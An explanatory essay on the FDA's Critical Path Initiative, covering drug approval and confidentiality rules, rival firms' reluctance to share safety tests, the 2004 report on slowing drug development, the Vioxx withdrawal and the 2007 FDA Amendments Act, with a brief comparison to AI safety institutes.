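# The FDA's Critical Path Initiative and the regulator as convener of rival firms' safety research

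## How drugs are approved and why rival firms kept their safety tests apart

The Critical Path Initiative is a programme that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, began in 2004 to modernise how companies develop, test and manufacture medical products. The agency argued that existing methods were outdated and that industry, universities and government should build better ones together. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit in Tucson, Arizona, opened the following year to organise the work, and rival drug companies began to compare their safety tests there. The initiative is also of interest outside medicine because several governments now run AI institutes that want rival developers to cooperate on safety research. Unlike the FDA, most of those institutes have no gatekeeping power, meaning the legal authority to keep a product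 off the market or to stop its testing.

### From animal tests to approval

Before testing a new arthritis pill in people, a company gives it to animals, usually rats and a non-rodent species such as dogs, at rising doses, and then examines their blood, urine and organs. If the highest doses damage the rats' kidneys, the company has to work out which dose is safe, whether human kidneys would react the same way, and whether doctors could catch the damage early. It can also drop the compound at this point without explaining why to the FDA.

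If the company continues, it files an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the animal results, the manufacturing details and the plan for the first human trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object. Under FDA guidance, the trial can go ahead without formal approval unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend the study.

Under the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, a company whose trial is put on hold before it begins may not give anyone the drug. If the trial is under way, the company may not recruit new patients, and those already taking the drug normally stop unless the FDA permits them to continue for their own safety. The agency can halt a first trial because volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or because the file contains too little information to judge the risk. It can also do so if the investigators are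 unqualified or the brochure is misleading. The FDA's examples include animal data that do not support the planned dose, route or duration. This example is relevant to the arthritis pill, because a four-week rat study would be weak support for six months of daily treatment in people.

Reviewers normally try to settle a problem with the company before ordering a clinical hold. The FDA can give the order by telephone, but must send written reasons within 30 days. The company must answer every deficiency, the FDA reviews the answer within another 30 days, and the trial stays closed until the agency lifts the hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) makes FDA advice on an IND "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with it.

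Human testing runs in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and is used to identify side effects and a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug to see whether it works against the disease. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand patients, enough to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. From phase 2 onward, the FDA can also stop a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its stated objectives. Throughout testing, the company must report serious, unexpected reactions that it suspects the drug caused, usually within 15 days, or within 7 if they are fatal or life-threatening. If patients on the arthritis pill began to lose kidney function, the agency could immediately impose a hold or terminate the IND.

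After phase 3, the company files a marketing application with the results of these studies. The FDA can refuse an application that is too incomplete to review. If it completes the review and cannot approve the drug in its current form, it sends a complete response letter. Most of these letters concern safety and efficacy, manufacturing, or whether a product is equivalent to an existing one, according to the FDA's July 2025 press release, *FDA Embraces Radical Transparency by Publishing Complete Response Letters*. A letter may recommend a remedy, which can be as expensive as a new clinical trial. The company cannot lawfully sell the drug until it satisfies the agency.

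### What the FDA knows and may not pass on

The FDA collects files this way from every company that tests new drugs on people in the United States. If five companies developing arthritis pills from the same chemical family all saw kidney damage, the FDA's reviewers would know, but each company would have only its own animal and trial results and whatever its rivals chose to publish. But the agency usually has no record of compounds that companies drop before filing an IND, so many toxic failures in animals remain in company archives, where neither the FDA nor competitors can learn from them.

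The law prevents a reviewer from simply warning the fifth company. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars the FDA from disclosing even the existence of an IND unless it is already public. For marketing applications, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) generally keeps the data, including all animal and human studies, confidential until the FDA sends an approval letter, even if the company has announced its application. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime and risks up to a year in prison and the loss of the job.

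Most of the exceptions are narrow. A trial participant can ask for a safety report about his or her own case. The FDA can release summaries of selected data when a specific pending issue needs public consideration, and it mostly does so for meetings of its outside advisory committees, according to *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), a set of proposals from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer advocacy group. A statute also requires the agency to release, on request, certain information about an application that the company has abandoned, unless the company maintains that it is still working on the drug.

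A company can also let a partner rely on its confidential information without disclosing it to the partner. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the company to submit the information to the FDA in a "drug master file" and authorise the partner to rely on it. Only the FDA's reviewers need to read the file. This arrangement suits a supplier with a secret manufacturing process, but a competitor cannot use it to find out which compounds poisoned rats.

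The law may not require all of this secrecy. The Center for Science in the Public Interest points out that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts commercial information partly on the basis of an assurance of confidentiality from the agency. As agencies currently interpret the exemption, silence counts as an assurance. The FDA could therefore tell companies at the time of submission that it will release certain material other than trade secrets, but it does not. The group still concludes that most of the disclosures it wants before approval would require the FDA to rewrite its regulations, and perhaps Congress to change the statute.

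Companies usually disclose their applications anyway. The same document cites a study in which they had already disclosed 97.6 percent of applications in 2016, mostly through press releases and financial filings. But a rival who relied on public announcements would have learned very little about why drugs fail. In *An Incomplete Response*, published in Life Science Leader, Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, describes how FDA researchers in 2015 compared 61 refusal letters with the press releases that followed. The companies had mentioned 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for refusal, or about 14 percent.

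The FDA has recently tried to make these letters public, with uneven results. It used to release a letter only if it later approved the drug, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025). In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 letters and said in a press release that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody shared the lessons of refusals. In September it added 89 letters on pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly, with trade secrets and confidential commercial information blacked out. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), said the letters could help companies with similar products but warned that they might also reveal an applicant's strategy to competitors in real time.

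An unnamed drugmaker made the same complaint in a formal petition in April 2026. BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026) reports that the petition called one published letter "a roadmap to competitors" for winning approval. The FDA stopped releasing letters that month and resumed in July. By 12 November it seemed to have stopped again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). The agency has proposed a rule to support the policy and asked Congress for explicit authority, which suggests its own lawyers are not sure it has that authority now. Even a settled policy would address only part of the problem, because rivals would learn why an application failed only at the end of development, and they still would not see the animal studies behind it.

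### Why each firm built its own tests

Drug companies ran the conventional animal studies because regulators expected them. They also developed their own tests to weed out bad compounds early. A company that can spot kidney damage in rats within two weeks avoids years of work on a drug that would have failed later, but it saves nothing by giving the test to a competitor.

Publishing a safety test also carried risks. To show that the test worked, a company had to disclose the compounds whose toxicity it had detected. These were the company's failures, and some were closely related to drugs it was still developing. A more sensitive test could also detect faint signs of injury from drugs that were otherwise doing well, and reviewers might ask about those signs when there was no agreement on what they meant. A cautious company therefore had good reason to use its new test internally and send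 the FDA results from the familiar ones.

A single company also could not easily prove that its test worked. It could try the test only on its own compounds, and perhaps only a few of those harmed the kidney in any given way. A test that identifies those few may fail on a rival's drugs. The evidence needed to find out was spread across several companies' archives, and no company had much reason to share its data first.

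Keeping the tests apart probably led companies to abandon useful drugs. Goldman, Compton and Mittleman (2013), in *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines*, reported that companies later used a shared set of kidney tests to re-examine promising compounds they had eliminated. They did not say how many of those compounds turned out to be safe. All three ran such partnerships and so had a stake in the subject, but the behaviour they reported makes sense, because a company with crude tests will discard some harmless compounds along with the harmful ones.

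### Cooperation and its legal limits

A biomarker is a measurable biological sign of injury, disease or response to a drug, such as a protein that appears in urine when the kidneys are damaged. Research is precompetitive when all rivals can use its results and they do not compete on them. Testing whether that protein reliably indicates kidney damage is precompetitive, but designing an arthritis pill that does not harm the kidneys is not. *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development* (Barrett, 2023) calls defining this domain "a major challenge" and notes that companies draw the boundary in different places.

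A consortium is a group of organisations that do research together under a written agreement. Goldman and colleagues report that C-Path's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which worked on kidney injury, had 18 pharmaceutical companies as members and identified seven biomarkers. The FDA later accepted all seven for use in animal studies, through a procedure it calls qualification.

Such a group also needs a convener to bring it together, set its agenda and run the process without owning the result. Barrett gives the example of the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body that hosts standing roundtables on health problems, and he treats neutrality as part of the definition. But convening and neutrality are better treated as separate ideas. The FDA can convene companies, but it is not a neutral third party because it also decides whether their drugs reach the market.

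Any meeting of competitors raises antitrust questions. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects, and a company that loses a private antitrust suit ordinarily pays three times the damage it caused. But under the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, which broadened a 1984 act, courts must judge each joint research venture by its actual effects on competition. Members can reduce their exposure further by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, naming the members and describing the venture's purpose. Once the government has published a notice of the venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, interest and legal costs.

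A notified consortium can still lose in court if its work unreasonably harms competition. The Act also does not protect some conduct, including any division of markets and the exchange of prices, costs or sales figures that the research does not reasonably require. Under these terms, eighteen companies could compare urine samples from rats as long as they did not discuss what they planned to charge. The law had been in place for twenty years when the Critical Path Initiative began, so fear of antitrust suits can explain only part of the companies' reluctance.

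Regulators and industry had agreed on safety tests before. In 1990 the drug regulators and industry associations of the United States, Europe and Japan founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). Companies had been repeating studies to meet each region's own requirements. The ICH wrote common guidelines on, for example, how long animal studies must last before a human trial of a given length, so a company could use much the same tests in all three regions.

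The conference harmonised regulators' requirements, but it did not create a standing research programme in which companies pooled data on their failed compounds to build better tests, or give companies access to one another's files. In the early 2000s toxicologists still looked for kidney damage largely by measuring creatinine and urea in the blood, which may rise only after the kidneys have lost much of their function. The FDA's 2004 report was about ageing tools like these.

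## The 2004 Critical Path report and its account of why drug development had slowed

The FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (March 2004) gave the agency's explanation of what it called the "pipeline problem". Companies were submitting fewer new medicines for approval, even though scientists had sequenced the human genome four years earlier and spending on biomedical research was still growing. The FDA concluded that the methods for testing medicines had fallen behind the science of discovering them.

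### From falling submissions to old tests

Submissions of new kinds of drugs and biological products had slowed worldwide since 2000. Discoveries were plentiful, so the FDA looked for the obstacle in the work between the laboratory and the market, which it called the critical path. In this work, a developer has to show that a product is safe and helps patients, and learn to manufacture it reliably in bulk.

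Governments were already spending more on translational research, which aims to turn laboratory discoveries into treatments faster. But those treatments would still have to pass the old tests. The FDA therefore asked for separate research on the tests themselves. It wanted the resulting standards, biomarkers, computer models and trial designs to be public, so that any developer could use them.

Most of the tools for testing safety were decades old. The FDA considered animal studies good at protecting volunteers in clinical trials, but they were slow, used large quantities of the drug, and could raise false alarms or miss the problem that later ended the drug's development. For many diseases, animal studies were also a poor guide to whether a drug would work, and a company often learned that a drug didn't work only from a large and expensive human trial. It then had to cover the cost of its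 failures with profits from a shrinking number of successes.

The FDA's main evidence was a fall in the success rate. A compound entering phase 1 had an estimated 8 percent chance of reaching the market, down from about 14 percent historically. At that rate, companies have to begin human tests on about 12.5 compounds for each one that reaches the market, up from about 7.1. If every compound cost the same to test, this change alone would raise testing costs per approved drug by 75 percent. The actual increase depends on when the extra compounds fail, because a phase 3 trial costs far more than a phase 1 trial.

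Estimates of the cost of bringing one medicine to market ranged from $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion, and the investment per launch had risen 55 percent in five years. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* (Mahajan and Gupta, 2010) reports that this investment rose from $1.1 billion per drug in 1995–2000 to $1.7 billion in 2000–2002. One company estimated that clinical failures from liver toxicity alone had cost it more than $2 billion over a decade. The FDA also cited an estimate that a 10 percent improvement in predicting failures before clinical trials could save $100 million per drug.

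Several of these figures came from consultants and industry sources. The FDA took the success rates from an article in In Vivo, a business magazine for the drug industry. The same article was one of its two sources for the cost range. The Boston Consulting Group supplied the $100 million estimate, and the liver figure came from a Technology Review article titled "Can Pfizer Deliver?" The FDA oversaw every US trial of an experimental drug, so it could presumably have calculated a success rate from its own files.

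The agency also restated the drop from 14 to 8 percent as a finding that a drug entering phase 1 in 2000 was "not more likely" to reach the market than one entering in 1985. This is a weaker claim than the original, which was that the odds had nearly halved. The restated claim must also have rested partly on a projection, since few drugs that entered trials in 2000 could have reached the market by early 2004.

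Some critics proposed simply lowering the safety standards. The FDA rejected this, saying that patients and doctors expect a drug on the market to have a well-understood safety record. But it conceded that imprecise tests can lead to conservative standards, because reviewers who cannot measure a risk have reason to assume the worst. Better tests therefore offered companies a way to get less cautious decisions without the agency accepting more risk.

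### Why the FDA put itself forward as convener

The FDA described itself as "ideally positioned to bring together the stakeholders". It claimed to hold the only broad knowledge of how products failed across whole fields of medicine. The claim was fair for drugs that had reached human trials, but not for those companies had dropped earlier. The agency's reviewers could suggest which problems deserved attention, but because of confidentiality rules, companies would have to supply much of the data.

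The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the initiative gave two further reasons. The agency did not compete with drug developers, so it could coordinate how they shared information. It also set the scientific standards for approval, so only the FDA could make a new test the accepted way to prove that a product was safe or effective. A university or trade association might have coordinated the sharing, but neither could promise that reviewers would accept the result.

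The FDA cited its own research on medical devices as evidence that its standards affected development. Where it had published guidance for a type of device, products were almost twice as likely to win approval after the first review, and approval took a third less time. This comparison probably overstates the effect of guidance, since the FDA may find it easier to write guidance for devices it already understands well.

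The report's strongest example was HIV. Researchers testing an HIV drug could wait to see which patients fell ill or died, or they could use a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. One candidate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, and a later one was the amount of virus in the blood. Before reviewers could rely on either, someone had to show that changes in the marker predicted what happened to patients. The FDA brought together the people who held the data, analysed it with industry and academic scientists, and then advised companies on how to design their trials.

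With these markers, some HIV drugs went from first human use to the market in as little as three and a half years. Clinical trials and review usually took about eight and a half years, according to *New Drug Development* (2006), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The urgency of the epidemic probably explains part of the difference. A company that measured CD4 cells on its own would have gained little time if the FDA had still required trials to measure deaths and illnesses.

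In the second example, several direct competitors made digital mammography machines, which people believed would detect breast cancer more accurately than film. Testing this would take a study of 40,000 patients, more than any one company could manage. The FDA proposed that four companies each study 10,000 patients under a common protocol, and the National Cancer Institute agreed to conduct the work. The companies and the institute shared the costs. The pooled results would show whether digital machines were better than film, and each company could also use the results for its own machine.

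This arrangement let the companies answer a question they all faced while still competing on their products. When the FDA described the trial in 2004, it had enrolled all its patients but was still following them. It was therefore evidence that rivals would cooperate, but not yet that their cooperation had produced a useful answer.

### The Opportunities List and its budget

The FDA promised to consult widely and publish a national list of the most important research projects, but the list was late. Milne and Kaitin wrote in *Down the Critical Path* (August 2005) that the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx had diverted the agency's staff and money to drug safety. They called the industry's support "lukewarm" and asked whether the FDA was willing to lead "or only cheerlead". They added that Congress was unlikely to pay for the initiative until the FDA had a working programme, but that the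 FDA could not build much of one without money. They recommended that the agency put one official in charge and form a formal partnership with industry and universities.

The FDA released the Critical Path Opportunities List in March 2006, with 76 projects in six areas: biomarkers, clinical trials, bioinformatics, manufacturing, urgent public health needs, and at-risk groups such as children. Biomarkers and trial design came first. *FDA Outlines Critical Path Opportunities* (Wechsler, 2006) describes proposals ranging from standard forms for recording trial data to computer models of how an implanted device would perform over many years. Some depended on companies pooling their records. For example, shared histories of patients with rare diseases could provide a comparison group for a new trial, which would then need fewer patients. The FDA and companies had also discussed a public database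 of unsuccessful trials.

According to the FDA, experts estimated that the new tools would modernise drug development by 2010 if the projects succeeded. The date was ambitious because it was only four years away, and a single drug typically spent seven years in clinical trials. The estimate was also hard to check because it included no criteria for recognising a modernised process, and the FDA described the 76 projects as a starting point that it expected to revise.

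The agency did not plan to run most of the projects. It expected a different organisation to lead each one, depending on who was willing to invest time and money, and offered to help assemble partnerships as its resources allowed. For some projects it would only convene the participants or pass on information. The agency itself would identify common problems, start collaborations and accept results from the new tools when it reviewed products. Wechsler cites the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, set up by C-Path and several drug companies, as an early model. The FDA's *Critical Path Opportunities Initiated During 2006* lists more than 40 activities.

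At first, most of the money came from the FDA's existing budget. According to the FDA's *Paving the Pathway for Innovation*, Congress appropriated $7.5 million for Critical Path projects for fiscal year 2008, and the agency awarded more than $3.5 million to outside contractors. The FDA called the appropriation Congress's first direct funding of the initiative, but the trade newsletter FDAnews reported it as an increase from $5 million the year before. The agency may have been counting only money that Congress had earmarked for the initiative. Wechsler noted that the increase was much smaller than the one first proposed. Even by the lowest estimate in the 2004 report, $7.5 million was less than 1 percent of the cost of developing one drug. The FDA could start collaborations with that sum, but other organisations would have to pay for most of the research.

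### Other explanations for the slowdown

The size of the fall in submissions depends heavily on the starting year. The GAO counted applications for new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient has never been on the US market. Companies submitted 50 of these in 1995 and 30 in 2004, a drop of 40 percent. But the 2004 figure was 7 percent higher than the 1993 figure, and up from a low of 23 in 2002. The mid-1990s look unusually productive, so a chart that begins near the peak makes the later years look worse.

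Approvals also peaked, in 1996, and then fell back to the levels of the early 1990s. Faster reviews may explain part of that peak. A 1992 law allowed the FDA to collect fees from companies to speed up its reviews, and the average time to approval fell from 669 days for applications submitted in 1993 to 442 days for those submitted in 2002. When an agency shortens its queue, approvals rise for a few years and then fall back, even if companies keep submitting at the same rate. But faster reviews cannot explain why submissions rose and fell, or why the industry's annual research spending grew by 147 percent after inflation between 1993 and 2004.

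The slowdown may not have been sudden. Scannell, Blanckley, Boldon and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this "Eroom's Law", spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computer chips improve rapidly. In a later essay, Scannell estimated that the number had fallen roughly a hundredfold by 2010.

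The GAO's figures fit this trend closely. Between 1993 and 2004, applications for new molecular entities rose 7 percent while spending rose 147 percent, so applications per dollar fell by 57 percent. A rate that halves every nine years would fall by the same percentage over those eleven years. The match is partly luck, because one series counts applications and the other counts approvals, but it suggests that the slowdown the FDA described was the recent part of a much older decline.

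That complicates the FDA's diagnosis, because unchanged tests can explain why success rates fail to improve but cannot by themselves explain why they fall. The FDA's implicit answer was that the drug candidates had changed, because new science was producing drugs that the old tests were not designed to judge. Scannell and colleagues named other changes. A new drug has to improve on the drugs patients can already take, which becomes harder as those drugs get better. Regulators had become stricter, and companies had moved towards screening compounds against single molecular targets, although scientists often did not understand how the target contributed to the disease.

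Experts consulted by the GAO agreed with the FDA that companies struggled to predict how drugs would behave in people. They also blamed companies for concentrating on drugs that might earn $1 billion a year and on drugs similar to existing ones, and for cancelling projects after mergers when those projects no longer met sales targets. Some critics thought that patent rules rewarded small changes to old products. Of the 1,264 applications submitted from 1993 to 2004, 68 percent were for modified versions of existing drugs. In *GAO Analysis Refutes Industry Myths About Drug Development (2006)*, Representative Henry Waxman and two senators took the GAO's study as proof that higher research spending had not given patients more treatments.

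The FDA was another possible cause. Members of the GAO's expert panel said that companies sometimes abandoned drugs because they did not know what evidence the agency would accept. Some analysts believed that the agency had begun to demand larger trials after several drugs proved dangerous and were withdrawn. The health department replied that companies often chose to collect the additional data, to support new claims or to distinguish their products from rivals'. *Prescription for Progress* (2006), a paper that supported the Critical Path Initiative, went further than the FDA and called for an approval process less restricted by regulation. The agency had acknowledged in 2004 that its manufacturing rules might have slowed the adoption of new methods, but it put most of the blame on the state of science, an explanation in which a regulator has an obvious interest.

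The evidence on clinical failures better supports the agency. The GAO's experts acknowledged that the failure rate in clinical trials had risen from 82 percent in 1996–1999 to 91 percent in 2000–2003. Companies were starting human tests on more compounds while submitting fewer finished drugs, so the losses were occurring in trials. However, a company that sends more weak candidates into trials will also see more failures, even if its tests are as good as before.

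Better safety tests could prevent only some of these failures. Mahajan and Gupta report that attrition was highest in phase 2, at 62 percent, compared with 45 percent in phase 3. Phase 2 tests whether a drug works, which a biomarker for kidney damage cannot show. The 2004 report also called for better tests of effectiveness, and Scannell has since moved closer to that position. The National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* describes his recent work on how well screening and disease models predict results in people, which it calls perhaps the major bottleneck in productivity.

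The number of approvals later recovered, but the success rate apparently did not. The FDA approved 21 novel drugs in 2003 and 50 in 2024, although the later count includes some biological products that the earlier one left out. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, estimated that 7.9 percent of the drugs entering phase 1 between 2011 and 2020 would win approval, almost exactly the figure that had alarmed the FDA in 2004.

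## The Vioxx withdrawal, the 2006 Institute of Medicine report and the 2007 law

On 30 September 2004, six months after the FDA argued in *Innovation or Stagnation* that new medicines reached patients too slowly, Merck withdrew the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). A long trial had just found that the drug nearly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other events involving blood clots. About 20 million people had reportedly taken it, and sales had reached $2.5 billion in the previous year, according to the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). Congress wanted to know why the FDA had been slow to act on a drug already in use, and the law it passed in 2007 addressed both that problem and the slow arrival of new medicines.

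### The VIGOR and APPROVe trials

Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx belonged to a new class, the COX-2 inhibitors, which companies hoped would be gentler on the stomach. The FDA reviewed it in six months and approved it in May 1999. In the FDA's written evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, Kweder (2004) wrote that the original data covered about 5,000 patients on Vioxx and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. One FDA reviewer still noted a theoretical risk to the heart and asked for more data.

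Merck's early evidence on how Vioxx affected the stomach came from endoscopy, in which doctors look into the stomach and count ulcers. Many ulcers never cause symptoms, so the FDA would not let Merck claim that Vioxx was safer until it had counted bleeding and other serious complications in a trial. For this purpose Merck ran the VIGOR trial, which enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, at least twice the usual dose, and the others took 500 milligrams of naproxen twice a day.

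Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach and gut problems, according to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But another review, *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*, reports that 18 patients on Vioxx had non-fatal heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, over an average of about seven months. That works out at about 0.8 and 0.2 per 100 patients per year. For cardiovascular events as a whole, *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives a relative risk of 2.37, with a range of uncertainty from 1.39 to 4.06.

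The trial had no placebo group, because patients with untreated rheumatoid arthritis would have been in pain and dropped out. The result could therefore mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks, that naproxen prevented them, or that the difference arose by chance. Protection by naproxen was plausible because the drug acts on blood platelets somewhat as aspirin does. The trial had also excluded people who took low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts, and nobody knew whether a risk seen at 50 milligrams applied to the lower doses that most patients took.

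Merck looked for an explanation of the VIGOR result in two placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory impairment. It found no difference in cardiovascular events between Vioxx and placebo, and concluded that naproxen had protected the VIGOR patients who took it. To explain the whole result, naproxen would have had to prevent nearly four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But there were only 22 heart attacks in VIGOR, so chance could have exaggerated the difference.

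Merck had VIGOR's preliminary results in March 2000 and gave them to the FDA in June. The agency's outside advisers discussed them in February 2001, but the label did not change until April 2002. Merck continued to promote the drug throughout the delay. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the senators that such a label change normally took several months at most. She and Merck both said the company had been supplying more data. The new label described the heart attacks under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings", and advised against long-term use of the 50-milligram dose.

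The APPROVe trial settled the question, although Merck had designed it to test whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. In the trial, 1,287 people took 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day and 1,299 took a placebo, for an average of about two and a half years. The review *Protective Effects of Long-Term Usage of Cyclo-Oxygenase-2 Inhibitors on Colorectal Cancer* reports clot-related events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.5 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, or about seven extra events for every 1,000 people treated for a year. The difference became clear only after 18 months. Naproxen could not explain it, because the comparison group took a placebo, and the Vioxx dose was ordinary.

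The trial's independent safety board alerted Merck on 23 September 2004, and the company withdrew the drug a week later. Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, said the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label but chose not to because patients had alternatives. The FDA credited its own "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials", which overstates its role. The agency had insisted that Merck monitor heart risks in its continuing trials, but the decisive evidence came from a study of colon polyps.

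### David Graham's estimate of the harm

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, had meanwhile studied Vioxx with the health insurer and hospital group Kaiser Permanente. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that the study used the records of 1.39 million patients, of whom 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 had taken Celebrex, Pfizer's rival COX-2 inhibitor. The risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high with high-dose Vioxx as with Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high with low-dose Vioxx.

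Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told the Senate committee that the Kaiser results implied nearly 28,000 excess cases in the United States, a figure he thought much too low. Using the risks from VIGOR and APPROVe instead, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 cases and said that 30 to 40 percent of these people had probably died. That would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

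Kweder replied that the estimated deaths came from a model built on assumptions and were "not real deaths", and that death rates in the two arms of VIGOR had been equal. Gilmartin called the published estimates "just speculation". When the committee's chairman, Senator Charles Grassley, asked for Merck's own figure, Gilmartin said nobody could make a reliable estimate.

Kweder's objection is stronger against Graham's estimate of deaths than against his estimate of heart attacks. In VIGOR, coronary disease killed five patients on Vioxx and four on naproxen, and in APPROVe it killed two on Vioxx and three on placebo. These numbers are too small to rule out an increase in deaths, but they don't directly support Graham's figure of 30 to 40 percent, which presumably reflects how often heart attacks kill people in general. The upper estimates also depend on how long patients took the drug, since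 the risk in APPROVe became clear only after 18 months. But this kind of harm can only be counted with a model, because doctors can't tell which patients would have had a heart attack anyway. Even Graham's lowest estimate was a great deal of harm from a painkiller that had several substitutes.

Graham also said that managers had pressed him to drop his conclusion that nobody should take the high dose. In its written statement, the FDA said that reviewers had questioned the conclusion and that he had revised it voluntarily. He complained more broadly that the office that approved a drug also decided what to do when it proved dangerous, while his own office had no power to act. He said the agency wanted 95 percent certainty of harm before it would intervene, which he compared to refusing an umbrella until the chance of rain reached 95 percent. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous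 drugs but also restrict some safe ones.

A trial of Pfizer's Celebrex also found more cardiovascular events than on placebo, and in early 2005 two FDA advisory committees met to consider the whole class. The review *COX inhibitors and breast cancer* reports that the committees voted unanimously that all three COX-2 inhibitors sold in the United States carried a cardiovascular risk. According to Kweder, Merck or Pfizer had sponsored, directly or indirectly, many of the epidemiological studies comparing these drugs.

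### The Institute of Medicine's findings

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to examine the drug safety system, and a 15-member committee reported on 22 September 2006. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Introduction* (2007), the committee did not judge whether a drug safety crisis existed or investigate individual drugs in depth. In the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), the committee also rejected the idea that every withdrawal means the approval was a mistake. Trials before approval usually involve selected patients for a limited time, so some risks appear only when many different people use the drug.

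The Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the FDA was poorly equipped to respond to safety problems in drugs already on sale. The agency could withdraw a drug that proved unsafe, but its authority to demand anything less drastic was unclear. To get a new warning or another study, it relied largely on negotiation and public pressure. A company could therefore prolong the discussions while it continued to sell the drug, and those over the Vioxx label took two years.

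The agency depended heavily on spontaneous reports to find new risks. Doctors, patients and companies send these in when they suspect a drug has caused harm. The reports can reveal a rare and striking injury, such as sudden liver failure in a young adult. They are much worse at revealing extra heart attacks among older people with arthritis, because a doctor has little reason to suspect the painkiller. They also do not show how many people took the drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The committee called the FDA's reporting system outdated and inefficient. It wanted the agency to test suspicions in large databases of health records, as Graham had done with Kaiser, and to monitor selected drugs actively.

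The committee partly endorsed Graham's complaint about the agency's structure. The safety office had no formal role in regulating drugs, and the committee wanted it to share authority with the Office of New Drugs over safety decisions after approval, but did not ask for an independent safety agency. The committee also blamed unstable leadership at the FDA for some of the problems and recommended a fixed six-year term for the commissioner.

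The FDA's funding reinforced its emphasis on approval. User fees from companies rose from 9.7 percent of the agency's budget for human drugs in 1994 to 44.7 percent in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010). Congress had reserved most of this money for reviewing applications, and in 2002 it let the FDA spend it on a drug's safety for only three years after approval. The committee thought the fee programme rewarded speed too heavily and wanted Congress to pay for the additional safety work from taxes.

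One of the committee's recommendations resembled the partnerships that the FDA had proposed in 2004. The committee wanted the health department to bring together drug companies, insurers, hospitals, consumer groups and the departments that ran military and veterans' health care. The members would choose, plan and fund studies to confirm whether marketed drugs were safe and effective, and Congress would supply the public share of the money. Competitors would share the cost, as in the Critical Path projects, but the studies would test drugs already on sale. A study comparing Vioxx with Celebrex would have been easier to trust if neither Merck nor Pfizer had controlled it.

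Drug companies were less alarmed than the committee, and an officer of their trade association said it would be a mistake to consider the system "seriously flawed" (Los Angeles Times, 2006). The FDA answered the 25 recommendations with a list of recent and new policy changes, several of which differed from what the committee had asked for, according to Citeline's *FDA's Selective Response to the IoM Drug Safety Report*. The committee warned that a separate safety centre might be needed if the reforms fell short, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

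### What Congress enacted and what it left out

President Bush signed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) on 27 September 2007. The law gave the FDA, for the first time, clear authority to require a company to study a serious risk after a drug's approval. It also let the agency order label changes and, for drugs with serious risks, require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a plan that might allow only specially trained doctors to prescribe the drug.

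The FDA and the company agree on a schedule for a required study, and the company reports periodically on its progress. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, a company that misses the deadlines, refuses a label change or neglects its risk plan breaks the law and can be fined. The Act bars the FDA from requiring a study if adverse event reports and its surveillance system would answer the question, or a clinical trial if a less burdensome study would do.

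The Act led to that surveillance system, later known as Sentinel, by requiring the FDA to look for harm in existing health records instead of waiting for reports. It also required companies to register more of their clinical trials in a public database. One title of the Act created an office of the chief scientist within the FDA, set up a nonprofit, the Reagan-Udall Foundation, to support the agency's work, and authorised the FDA to enter critical path partnerships.

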